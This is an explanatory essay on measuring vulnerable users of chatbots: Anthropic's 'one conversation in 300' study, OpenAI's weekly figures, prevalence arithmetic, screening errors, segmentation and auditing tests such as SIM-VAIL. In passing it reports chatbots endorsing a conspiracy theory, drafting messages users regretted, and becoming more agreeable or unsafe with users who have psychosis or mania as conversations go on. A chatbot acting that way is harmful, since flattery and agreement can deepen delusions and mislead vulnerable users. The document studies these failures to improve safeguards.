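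### One conversation in 300

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a different kind of figure in January 2026. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives, by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgments for them, or scripting their personal decisions. They also rated four conditions, including vulnerability, that might make this more likely.

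A small language model first removed conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation, using a four-level scale for vulnerability.

| Level | Condition of the user | An example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with adequate support and ordinary stress | Some remaining nerves on busy roads after a car accident three years ago |
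| Mild | One difficulty, but coping well | A breakup three weeks ago, still going out with friends |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major disruption or several difficulties at once | Panic attacks before work almost every morning |
| Severe | Extreme distress, near-total isolation or danger | Two weeks without leaving the flat, and thoughts of self-harm |

Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, or roughly 5,000 in the sample. They found moderate or severe vulnerability in 31,222 conversations, about 2%.

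The scale rates the user's condition at the time of the conversation, so it is much closer to the state view than to a list of groups. Past trauma does not count as a vulnerability if the person has recovered, and neither does diabetes that someone has managed well for 15 years. Anne's two earlier episodes of depression would not raise her rating in an ordinary week.

Her sister Carol would probably score none in January, when she wanted spreadsheet formulas, and mild in March, when she was grieving but writing sensibly. Her April messages are harder to rate. Under the instructions, the model must rely on what the user has written, though it may infer distress from an event such as a relative's grave diagnosis. Her brother's death and two sleepless nights should raise her score, but she also writes that she has never felt so clear.

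Part of Anthropic's scale reflects the view that vulnerable users are a fixed group. A user under 18 typically goes up one level, so a teenager with ordinary worries counts as mildly vulnerable. The scale also takes little account of how long a condition has lasted. One of its severe examples is a person with no friends whose family broke off contact two years ago. This may be an ordinary week for that person, so it would not count as a vulnerable state if each user were compared with their own norm. The scale instead compares every user with the same standard, so a severe rating can describe a recent crisis or years of hardship.

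### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues tested the larger model on 50 conversations, chosen to include many that looked severe. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

Rating conversations one level too high can still distort the count for a rare category. The sample contained about five moderate conversations for each severe one. If the model rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors alone would account for roughly half of the 5,000 rated severe. A single human rater is also a weak standard, since another person might draw the line between moderate and severe elsewhere.

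The small model made mistakes too. In a separate test, it discarded about 9% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on vulnerability or one of the three other conditions. Both tests used conversations that people had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down, so the error rates in everyday traffic could differ. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise.

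Their study is still some of the best evidence that vulnerability goes together with harmful influence. The more vulnerable the user was, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Signs of actual harm also became more common. For instance, some users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and others acted on a conspiracy theory it had endorsed.

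Part of this link may come from the rating instructions. They tell the model to rate the same flattering answer as more serious when the stakes are high, and they list mental health crises as high stakes. A user in crisis would then score higher for both vulnerability and distortion even if Claude treated them like everyone else. The instructions for moral judgments have the opposite effect, because they excuse reassurance during acute distress. Conversation length may also contribute to the link, since the model has more chances to find both vulnerability and distortion in a long conversation. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they could not check whether Claude influenced the same person more in a bad week than in a good one.

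### Conversations are not people

Claude's figure of one severe conversation in 300, or 0.33%, is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that Claude's users are about twice as troubled.

Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 conversations in a week, and 33 of those conversations, or 0.33%, show severe vulnerability. The share of users who were severely vulnerable that week could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one person had all 33 conversations, to 3.3%, if 33 people had one each. OpenAI's 0.15% falls within that range.

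The result also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations. A programmer may open fifty conversations in a week and write about despair in one, which adds one person to a count of users but little to a share of conversations. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the share of severe conversations would fall even if nobody felt better.

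The two companies also looked for different things. Anthropic's severe level includes active eating disorders, ongoing abuse, heavy drinking and extreme isolation, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure is comparable with the British financial regulator's far larger count of vulnerable adults, which uses a much wider definition. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability, and they rightly describe these as conversations rather than people. Multiplying the estimate by 365 would not give the number of people affected in a year, and the size of the error is unknown.

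### From a week to a year

OpenAI's 0.15% is a *period prevalence*, the share of a population that is in a given condition at some point during a stated period. The period here is a week, and the share over a year depends on how often the same people are counted again in other weeks.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week for a year, that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and that OpenAI detects these signs perfectly. There are then 1.2 million affected user-weeks in each week and 62.4 million in the year. The number of people behind them is

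$$\text{people affected in a year} = \frac{\text{affected user-weeks}}{\text{average number of affected weeks per affected person}}$$

OpenAI's figure gives the top of this fraction but not the bottom. The table shows four possibilities.

| Assumption | Affected weeks per affected person | Share of users over a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people every week | 52 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
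| Episodes last four weeks, and nobody has two | 3.8 | 2.1% | 16.5 million |
| Everyone has the same 0.15% chance each week, whatever happened before | 1.04 | 7.5% | 60 million |
| Different people every week | 1 | 7.8% | 62.4 million |

With four-week episodes, a quarter of the affected users, or 0.0375% of all users, must leave the group each week, and the same number must join it. The first week contributes 0.15% of users and each of the other 51 weeks adds 0.0375%, for a total of 2.06% over the year. The average is slightly under four weeks because the start and end of the year cut some episodes short. In the third case, a user has a 99.85% chance of being unaffected in any one week and a 92.5% chance of being unaffected in all 52, since $0.9985^{52} \approx 0.925$, so 7.5% of users are affected at least once.

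The real number of users changes, and people who try ChatGPT for a month and leave would lower the yearly share. But the table's minimum and maximum numbers of people would still hold. As long as 0.15% of 800 million users are affected every week, the total for the year must be between 1.2 million and 62.4 million people.

Neither extreme is believable, since suicidal thoughts in the phone studies varied a great deal both between people and over time in the same person. As a rough check, about 1.5% of adults in the 2022 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If that held for ChatGPT's users, the average affected person would show signs in about five weeks of the year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's users live all over the world, some are minors, and OpenAI's definition includes intent without a plan. Still, a yearly share of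 7.5% would be five times the survey's figure.

### How many enter, and how long they stay

The yearly share is uncertain because the weekly one combines two quantities. *Incidence* is the rate at which people newly enter a condition, and *duration* is how long they stay in it. For a rare condition whose rate is steady,

$$\text{prevalence} \approx \text{incidence} \times \text{average duration}$$

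A weekly share of 0.15% could mean that 1.2 million people enter a suicidal crisis every week and leave it within the week. It could also mean that 300,000 enter each week and stay for four weeks, or that about 23,000 enter each week and stay for a year. If every episode lasts $D$ weeks and nobody has more than one, the yearly share is

$$P_{\text{year}} = P_{\text{week}}\left(1 + \frac{51}{D}\right)$$

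With episodes of twelve weeks, for example, 0.15% a week becomes about 0.8% a year, or 6.3 million people.

This also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If OpenAI reported 0.30% next year, twice as many people might be entering a crisis each week, or the same number might be taking twice as long to recover. A chatbot that prolonged crises but never started one would raise prevalence without changing incidence. Someone who knew only the prevalence could easily mistake this for a rise in new cases.

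A weekly count also includes people who are vulnerable for only a few hours, as Carol is on her worst night in April. If every crisis lasted one day, only about 0.02% of users would be in one on any given day, even though 0.15% had been in one during the week. The shorter the crises are, the more a weekly figure overstates how many people need help at any one moment, and the more people have one over a year.

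Real users presumably differ in how often they show suicidal signs. Suppose 1% of users are persistently susceptible and each has a 7.5% chance of showing such signs in a given week, while everyone else has a chance of about 0.076%. Each group then accounts for about half of the users affected in any week, who together make up 0.15% of all users.

Over a year, nearly all of the susceptible users, about 8 million people, are affected at least once. About 31 million other users are affected too, most of them in only one week each. The yearly share is about 4.8%, and four fifths of the people affected come from outside the susceptible group. A researcher who examined one week's cases would correctly find that half came from a small group at high risk, while one who examined the whole year for the same users would correctly find mostly people whom nobody would have identified as at risk.

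People who are in trouble often, or for a long time, are more likely to be in trouble when a count is taken. Any snapshot therefore contains a larger share of them than there is among all the people who are in trouble at some point. This applies to hospital wards, survey weeks and a week of ChatGPT conversations.

### Errors that look like people coming and going

The arithmetic so far is for a detector that makes no errors. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

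The *sensitivity* of such a detector is the share of affected users it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of unaffected users it does not flag. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 99.9% for each user-week, which would be impressive for a program that has to tell despair from dark humour. Among a million users, 1,500 are affected, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 998,500 others, so only about 57% of its flags are correct.

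For psychosis and mania, at 0.07% of users, about 39% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If a detector like this flagged 0.15% of users, the true share would be only about 0.06%. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't report its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or whether it had already corrected the 0.15% for false alarms.

Errors distort a yearly figure even more. Suppose vulnerable users are a fixed group, the same 0.15% of users every week of the year, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users each week. If its mistakes are random, it flags mostly different people each time. The chance that a user who isn't vulnerable is never flagged during the year is $0.999^{52}$, or about 95%, so about 5% of these users are wrongly flagged at least once.

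A company that counted everyone its detector flagged during the year would report 5.2% of users as suicidal, when only 0.15% ever were. At 800 million users, the difference is about 40 million people, who would wrongly appear to have passed through a suicidal state. The detector would also miss each affected user in about one week out of ten, so a constant condition would look like separate episodes of about ten weeks each.

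Some errors have the opposite effect. One set of conversations in the Anthropic study consisted of long role-plays about characters who were suicidal, harming themselves or suffering abuse. Sharma and colleagues could seldom tell whether the story related to the user's own life. A novelist who spends six months on such a character may set off the same detector every week. A handful of such writers would make false alarms look like lasting vulnerability, so it is impossible to tell from the yearly figure alone whether errors have raised or lowered it.

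### People who never mention it

Even a perfect detector would count only people whose conversations show signs that they are suicidal. OpenAI measures its system by the share of unsafe conversations it finds. A suicidal man who asks ChatGPT for a pasta recipe has not had an unsafe conversation, so missing him does not count as an error. If half of suicidal users gave no sign of it, the true weekly share would be 0.30% instead of 0.15%.

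A weekly count can also make a long state look short when people don't mention it every week. Suppose a woman is suicidal for eight weeks but writes about it only in the second and seventh. The company's records would show two week-long crises with a month of good health between them. If many people write about it this irregularly, the count will overstate how quickly vulnerability passes.

People may also become more open over time. In a separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became markedly more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They suggested that people had become more willing to confide in Claude, that different people were now leaving ratings, or that people's lives had become harder, which they thought unlikely. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. A rise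 in OpenAI's 0.15% would be ambiguous for the same reasons, and a fall would be ambiguous too, since distressed users might have moved to another chatbot.

On the other hand, conversations with chatbots capture some distress that people hide elsewhere. In the Anthropic study, some severely vulnerable users said they could not tell their doctors or therapists how bad things were. Others refused to contact a crisis line or anyone they knew. A clinic's records would understate the trouble these people were in or leave them out. Company figures quite possibly miss many people and still include many whom no other count would find.

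### What a company could publish

The most useful additional figure would be a *repeat rate*, the share of users flagged in one week whom the detector flags again after a given time. The table gives the repeat rates that different patterns would produce. Every pattern has 0.15% of users affected each week, and all except the last assume a perfect detector.

| Pattern | Flagged again the next week | Flagged again 26 weeks later |
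|---|---|---|
| The same people every week | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes last four weeks, and nobody has two | 75% | 0% |
| Everyone has the same chance each week | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| A susceptible 1% of users accounts for half of each week's cases | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| The same people every week, with the imperfect detector described above | 52% | 52% |

The repeat rate for the next week mainly shows how long episodes last, and the rate after half a year shows whether the same people return. Repeat rates would also help show when false alarms make turnover look higher than it is. With the imperfect detector, the yearly total of 5.2% looks like constant turnover, but a repeat rate of 52% after half a year would be very unlikely unless a large share of those flagged were the same people throughout.

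To measure how long episodes last, a company would need a rule for when an episode ends, because someone who writes nothing alarming for two weeks may have recovered or may just have been on holiday. The company should also publish the spread of lengths as well as the average. An average of four weeks could describe people who all take about a month to recover, or nine people who recover in a week and one who takes 31 weeks.

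Yearly figures would be easy to compare with national surveys, but even a monthly figure would narrow the range. If 0.15% of users are affected in one week, the share affected over four weeks is 0.15% if the same people are affected every week, about 0.26% if episodes last four weeks, and about 0.6% if every user is equally likely to be affected each week. OpenAI could have told these possibilities apart within a month of its October announcement.

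Error rates take the most work to measure. Checking flagged conversations shows how many flags are wrong but not how many cases the detector missed. To estimate the missed cases, people would have to read a large random sample of unflagged conversations, and the condition is so rare that they would read thousands before finding a single case. The company would also need to report whether false alarms repeatedly fall on the same users.

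Privacy is an obstacle to tracking users over time. OpenAI must already group conversations by user to report what share of users showed signs of being suicidal in a given week, but measuring a repeat rate over six months would require it to keep a record for that long of which users had seemed suicidal. Privacy rules limited Anthropic's researchers to single conversations. A company could follow a sample of consenting users instead of keeping records on everyone, though the vulnerable users who consent may not be typical of vulnerable users in general.

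## Should products still sort users into vulnerable and ordinary segments?

A company that knew the repeat rate would know how much vulnerable moments are concentrated in the same people. It would still have to decide whether to put those people in a *segment*, a category of users it treats differently from the rest. Altman's promise to relax ChatGPT for users without mental health problems requires two such segments, vulnerable and ordinary.

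Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, described the main difficulty with this kind of sorting in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In his example, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over had the highest individual risk but only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had a very low risk but half of the affected babies, because they had so many more babies in total.

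The same arithmetic applies to chatbot users. Suppose a segment contains a share $g$ of all users, and its members have vulnerable moments $r$ times as often as everyone else. The share of vulnerable moments that occur outside the segment is

$$\frac{1-g}{(1-g)+gr}$$

| Size of the segment | Outside share if $r = 2$ | Outside share if $r = 10$ | Outside share if $r = 50$ | Break-even $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
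| 1% of users | 98% | 91% | 66% | 99 |
| 5% of users | 90% | 66% | 28% | 19 |
| 25% of users | 60% | 23% | 6% | 3 |

If 5% of users are in the vulnerable segment and they are vulnerable ten times as often as other users, about 66% of vulnerable moments happen to people outside it. The segment accounts for most vulnerable moments only if its members are vulnerable more than 19 times as often as other users.

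In the donated ChatGPT histories, the vulnerable segment would be the 195 of 766 participants with at least moderate symptoms of depression. They talked about mental health 1.8 times as often as the others, but a segment of that size would have to do so 2.9 times as often to account for half of the conversations about mental health. If all participants had the same number of conversations, about 61% of those about mental health would have come from participants with milder or no symptoms. The two groups' actual averages were close, at 238 and 246 conversations per person.

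Segmenting users works better for identifying conversations that show self-blame or hopelessness. In the two weeks before the questionnaire, higher scorers had such conversations at 3.8 times the rate of other users, so only about 44% of these conversations came from people below the threshold. But the questionnaire covers the same two weeks, so it measures users' state at the time as much as it identifies a fixed group.

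Medical researchers have seen Rose's pattern over much longer periods. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues report in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* that over 29 years, most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed dementia. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies Rose's argument to suicide and recommends measures for the whole population alongside protection for susceptible individuals.

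Rose also warned that comparing individuals can hide a cause that affects everybody. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the sick would differ from the healthy only in their susceptibility. Millions of people use the same version of a chatbot. If it tends to agree with whatever they believe, doctors who compare deluded users with healthy ones will find differences in psychiatric history, sleep and drug use, and may miss that the chatbot contributed to all the cases. So although doctors found predispositions in nearly every published case, the chatbot's design could still have a large effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare different chatbots, or the same one before and after an update.

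### When a segment is worth having

A segment can be the best place to spend money even when most vulnerable moments occur outside it, because each member is more likely to be vulnerable. Suppose a company has 100,000 users, 5,000 of them in a segment. In a given week, each member has a 1 in 100 chance of being vulnerable, and every other user has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, 50 members and 95 other users would be vulnerable that week.

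If trained staff check on users, they will find one vulnerable person for every 100 members of the vulnerable segment, but only one for every 1,000 other users. A company that can make only 5,000 checks should use them on the segment. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains this advantage with the "number needed to treat", the number of people who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. That number is lower where the illness is more common.

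The comparison is different for a safeguard that is easy to give everyone. A change to the model that protected a fifth of all vulnerable users would help 29 of the 145. A safeguard that protected half of the vulnerable users in the segment, and nobody else, would help 25. But if members of the segment were vulnerable fifty times as often as other users, 250 of them would be vulnerable that week. The change to the model would then help 69 people, and the safeguard for the segment would help 125. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* also concludes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases of a disease arise within it.

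Measures applied to everyone also have drawbacks, which Rose listed. *Combating Disease Mongering* repeats his point that each person has only a small chance of benefiting, while everyone is exposed to the side effects. A chatbot that recommended a therapist in every sad conversation would irritate many people for each one it helped. Sehgal and colleagues add that users may learn to dismiss these recommendations.

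These calculations assume that the company knows who belongs in the segment. The program for recognising depression from people's language would have flagged 36% of the participants in the ChatGPT histories. If flagged and unflagged people with similar symptoms talked about mental health equally often, the flagged segment would account for only 39% of conversations about mental health. Its members would talk about mental health 1.1 times as often as everyone else, because the program misclassified so many people.

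For sorting to work, users also have to stay in their segments. Rose pointed out that high cholesterol can come and go over a lifetime, so doctors who screen for it have to keep repeating the test. A company that sorted its users by mood would also have to keep retesting them, at intervals shorter than the moods last.

Segments work best when a company can accurately identify who belongs to them, users belong for as long as the special treatment lasts, and those users are at much higher risk than others. Segments are also useful when a safeguard is too expensive or intrusive to apply to everyone. Age meets these conditions better than a history of low mood, although companies still have trouble determining users' ages.

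### The case against blanket restriction and against lists

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues, a team of philosophers and engineers in China, proposed replacing segments with a more flexible approach. They focus on chatbots that present themselves as caring by remembering personal details, talking about their own feelings and keeping up what users experience as a relationship. They reject making these chatbots safer by restricting them either for everyone or for listed groups.

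Restricting everyone might mean refusing to discuss self-harm or removing warm language from every answer. Xu and colleagues object that such restrictions take away real benefits. They cite a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. About 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is some evidence of a benefit, but the survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group.

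They also argue that restriction targets the wrong source of harm. A user's delusion may grow through dozens of small agreements, each harmless on its own. A chatbot that offers cool, practical answers at any hour could do as much damage as one that offers sympathy. Finally, they expect users who lose a sympathetic chatbot to move to less regulated ones, where nobody can see what happens to them. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how many would move.

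Their case against lists starts from the ethicists' objections and adds problems specific to software. They describe a 78-year-old woman who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. A product with separate rules for old, ill and isolated people must combine those rules for her. If it applies the strictest rule, the user with the most difficulties gets the most restricted product. If it applies whichever rule matches first, her protection depends on the order in which a programmer wrote them. Users also learn which personal details trigger restrictions and stop sharing them.

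The argument against restricting everyone does not apply to every universal default. Xu and colleagues want chatbots to keep a calm tone, avoid endearments and never claim a unique understanding of the user. They argue that almost everyone who uses such a chatbot for long becomes attached to some degree. In practice these rules would apply to every conversation, and Rose's arithmetic supports them.

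### Vulnerability situations

Xu and colleagues want companies to assess *vulnerability situations*. A situation combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern forming in the relationship, and the product's setting. The setting includes whether the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, whether it is always available, and whether its maker profits from longer use. On this account, Carol's grief becomes dangerous in April only when combined with her request to confirm a suspicion, a theory that grows from night to night, and a chatbot that answers at three in the morning.

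They distinguish five types of situation by what is at stake for the user.

| Type | What is at stake | How a caring answer can do harm | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Life and bodily safety | It soothes someone who needs urgent help | Interrupt and state the urgency, but give people with lasting illnesses ordinary practical help |
| Emotional | Control over one's feelings | It mirrors distress, or reassures so often that the user needs more | Acknowledge the feeling before advising, and limit reassurance |
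| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | Its agreement looks like evidence | Put accuracy before agreement and separate feelings from facts |
| Autonomy | Making one's own decisions | It presents one option as the caring choice, or gradually takes over deciding | Keep alternatives visible and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | Ties with other people | It becomes easier to talk to than people are | Avoid claims of exclusivity and encourage human contact |

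Carol is in at least two of these situations in April. Asking the chatbot to confirm her theory puts her in a cognitive situation, and her grief puts her in an emotional one. Xu and colleagues expect such overlaps. The chatbot should meet the requirements of every situation that applies and prioritize the most urgent.

They describe the assessment as a loop in which the chatbot looks for cues in the conversation and identifies the situations those cues suggest. It then weighs seven ethical principles, which include avoiding harm, supporting the user's own decisions and strengthening ties with other people. It adjusts its answer accordingly and escalates the case if the danger is severe and already present. The chatbot repeats the assessment when the situation changes.

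Four guardrails limit what the chatbot may do. *Minimal inference* means drawing only the conclusions the answer requires. The chatbot can decline to endorse Carol's theory without deciding whether she is psychotic. *No persistent classification* means every assessment expires when the situation ends. *Contestability* lets users dispute an assessment and requires that their objection affect what happens next. *Proportionality and reversibility* require measures no more intrusive than the danger justifies, preferably ones the chatbot can undo.

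Contestability, the right to dispute an assessment, is hardest to apply when it matters most. Carol types that she has never felt so clear, so she would surely reject the suggestion that lost sleep has affected her judgment. Letting her objection end the extra care would remove the protection when she needs it, but continuing the care regardless would make her right to object meaningless. As a compromise, the chatbot could let her turn off reminders to rest but still refuse to endorse the theory.

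Nobody has yet shown that this framework protects users better than a list does. Xu and colleagues call it normative, meaning it describes what chatbots should do, and accept that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations or respond to them as the framework requires. They also call the five types heuristic and say the boundaries between them are a matter of emphasis. Two companies could therefore both adopt the framework and still treat the same conversation differently.

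### Group status as a starting point

Xu and colleagues keep lists of groups but change their purpose. In their words, "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." They treat group membership as a *prior*, a starting assumption that later evidence can strengthen or overturn. They reject using it as a *gate*, where membership alone decides how the product treats someone.

Suppose a company offers extra care to users it estimates have at least a 30% chance of being in a vulnerable state. It starts with an estimate of 1% for Carol and 10% for her sister Anne, who has told the chatbot about her two episodes of depression. Both then write something that is five times as common among people in a vulnerable state as among others. The estimate rises to about 5% for Carol and 36% for Anne, so only Anne gets extra care.

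If Carol and Anne each write something 100 times as common in a vulnerable state as in an ordinary one, the chance of being in a vulnerable state is about 50% for Carol and 92% for Anne, and both get extra care. On a day when Anne's messages are five times less common in a vulnerable state, her chance falls to about 2%, and the chatbot treats her like anyone else. A gate would give only Anne extra care, and would do so on all three days.

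Xu and colleagues describe the prior in words rather than probabilities. In their version, group membership can also change how strongly the chatbot responds once it has identified a situation. An answer acceptable with a warning for most adults might be unacceptable for a member of an exposed group. If this effect is strong enough, the prior starts to work like a gate.

Products arguably have to treat minors as a separate segment. Xu and colleagues think the main danger for a child is that thousands of pleasant conversations teach a false idea of what relationships are like, before the child is able to question it. No single conversation shows this, so the chatbot has to rely on knowing the user's age. It also can't tell from a conversation that the danger is absent, so it has to give the child extra protection every time until adulthood. In practice this is a rule for a whole group, and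 it is justified.

The same reasoning might extend to some adults. Early mania can look like confidence and high spirits, so a man with bipolar disorder may write his most cheerful messages just as an episode begins. A chatbot that had access to his history could treat those messages as a possible warning sign. But he would have to volunteer that history, since the rule of minimal inference forbids the chatbot from guessing it, and the chatbot would have to retain it.

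### How long should a chatbot remember?

The rule that every assessment must expire conflicts with another part of the same proposal. Xu and colleagues write that attachment to a chatbot grows too slowly to show in any one session, yet they want the chatbot to notice it early and step in gently. Sehgal and colleagues met the same difficulty with people who keep returning for support, and suggest that chatbots consider earlier sessions when deciding how to respond.

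Suppose Anne talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes a night in January and for three hours a night by July. Her nightly total grows by only about six minutes each week. In a system that keeps only one week of records, this could easily look like ordinary variation, but six months of records would show a ninefold increase.

A product also needs memory to recognise a vulnerable state. Without it, the product can compare a user only with other people, not with her usual self. It would keep reacting to someone who always writes gloomily and miss a usually cheerful person whose messages have turned flat. Sehgal and colleagues propose offering sources of help only when someone discloses unusually much by their own standards, which requires a record of how much they usually disclose.

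The strongest practical reason to let assessments expire is that many of them will be wrong. The earlier detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected users each week. If flags never expire, about 5% of unaffected users will have a false flag after one year and 23% after five. If each flag expires after four weeks, only about 0.4% will have one at any time. The drawback is for people whose crises return, since someone who becomes suicidal every three months would look like a new case each time.

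A company could delete its conclusions about which users are vulnerable but keep their conversations, which people often want to save anyway. The chatbot could then reassess each user from the full record whenever it needed to. This would keep an old mistake from staying on file unchecked, but it would do little for privacy because the company could rebuild the deleted conclusions in seconds.

*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) describes how language models can already infer a person's location, income and sex from ordinary text, at a small fraction of what human readers would cost. A product that keeps updating its profile of a user may hold more information about her than any list of vulnerable users would, even if it never labels her "vulnerable".

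They also worry about what such a picture leaves out. If a drinker lives in a poor district full of cheap alcohol, a chatbot can record the district as one of his personal risks and advise him on it, but it cannot change the district. Their article is mainly conceptual, and it sets out predictions that others could test. The problem is less severe in one respect for companion chatbots, because the company can change some of the user's situation, including the chatbot's constant availability and the pressure to keep talking.

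Stigma is another reason to be careful with records. A note that a user showed signs of mania in April could reach a court or an employer through a legal demand or a leak. It could also keep affecting the chatbot's answers long after the user had recovered. People who tell a chatbot what they hide from their doctors may stop if they learn that it keeps such notes.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different kinds of information for different lengths of time. Conclusions about someone's mental state could expire within weeks. Counts, such as hours of use and the share of use at night, could last for months, since they can reveal a slow change without naming an illness. These counts are poor evidence on their own, because a nurse who starts working nights would show the same change as someone who cannot sleep. So they would justify only a mild response, such as showing the user the pattern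 and asking about it.

Sehgal and colleagues suggest something similar, an optional summary of recurring themes, but they oppose using private histories to screen people for depression without their knowledge. A user could also choose to have the chatbot remember a diagnosis. But like naming a trusted contact, this helps only people who choose it while they are well.

### Tests with users who never change

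Sorting simulated users raises none of these problems, and it is a good way to test how chatbots treat users in trouble. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a test in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot answers, and another model scores the answers.

The 30 user profiles each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. A simulated user with each profile talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The simulated users were told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a mistake.

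Among users with a disorder, the chatbots behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They behaved better with healthy simulated adults who had the same six aims. Newer models were generally safer, except those from xAI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, close to the minimum of 1 on a ten-point scale, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how current chatbots rank.

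The chatbots' behaviour also got worse as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Part of this decline comes from the study's design, because the simulated user kept pushing for a failure and the conversation stopped once one occurred. For the same reason, the scores don't show how often real users get bad answers. The scoring model was about as reliable as a clinician. Its ratings correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while clinicians' ratings correlated with one another's at 0.41.

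In a follow-up, Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations that had gone wrong and rewrote the user's last message to be calmer. The chatbots' next answers were much safer. When they instead replaced the chatbot's first bad answer with a better one, its later answers were still safer five exchanges later.

The first of these results suggests that chatbots respond strongly to the latest message. That helps someone who has really calmed down, but it could be dangerous for Carol, who might write one calm message at two in the morning and return to her theory half an hour later.

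The five vulnerabilities include both lasting and passing conditions. Insecure attachment can last for many years, but mania comes in episodes. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe all five as traits, and each simulated user keeps the same one throughout. SIM-VAIL can therefore show that chatbots treat a manic user worse than a healthy one, but it can't show whether a chatbot would detect that a healthy user is becoming manic.

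Some dangers come from facts that users leave out. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, using characteristics such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated each answer's safety, first for an unspecified user and then for the person in a profile.

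For highly vulnerable people, the safety rating of the same answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question raised the rating to nearly 4, still about a point below the rating for an unspecified user. The rating did not differ significantly between facts chosen by professionals and facts ranked by ordinary users according to what they would be likely to mention. On health questions, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average.

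Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts. A model given details of somebody's debts and illness may give a lower rating to any answer, good or bad, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result supports the group view more than most findings about chatbots do. Debt and chronic illness often last for years, and they can make an answer dangerous even when the user is calm and well rested. Kempermann and colleagues recommend that testers report results separately for each level of vulnerability, which a company can do without assigning any real customer to a segment.

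### A test in which the user changes

In their March 2026 slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer and colleagues write that a chatbot's answer can be fluent and kind but clinically wrong because the model has misjudged the user's current state. They plan to work next on recognising that state. Testing this ability would require simulated users whose state changes during the test.

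Carol could appear in four versions of a 20-message conversation that all end with the same question, such as whether she should ring her brother's old colleague tonight.

| Carol's state | What the chatbot should do | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | Answer normally | Treating her as fragile |
| Vulnerable throughout | Take care from early on | Becoming less careful as the conversation continues |
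| Ordinary, then vulnerable from message 10 | Adjust within a few messages | Carrying on in the earlier tone |
| Vulnerable, then recovering from message 10 | Return to normal gradually | Relaxing after one calm message, or never relaxing |

Because the last question is identical, any consistent difference between the answers must come from what Carol wrote before it. Testers could also count how many messages the chatbot takes to respond when she becomes vulnerable and when she recovers. A chatbot that is always cautious would do well with a permanently vulnerable user but fail with Carol after she recovers.

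Researchers could test the idea of a prior by running every version twice, once with a user who mentions past depression at the start and once with a user who doesn't. The history should matter most when later signs are ambiguous. Four versions, two histories, nine chatbots and three repetitions would make 216 conversations, about a quarter as many as in SIM-VAIL.

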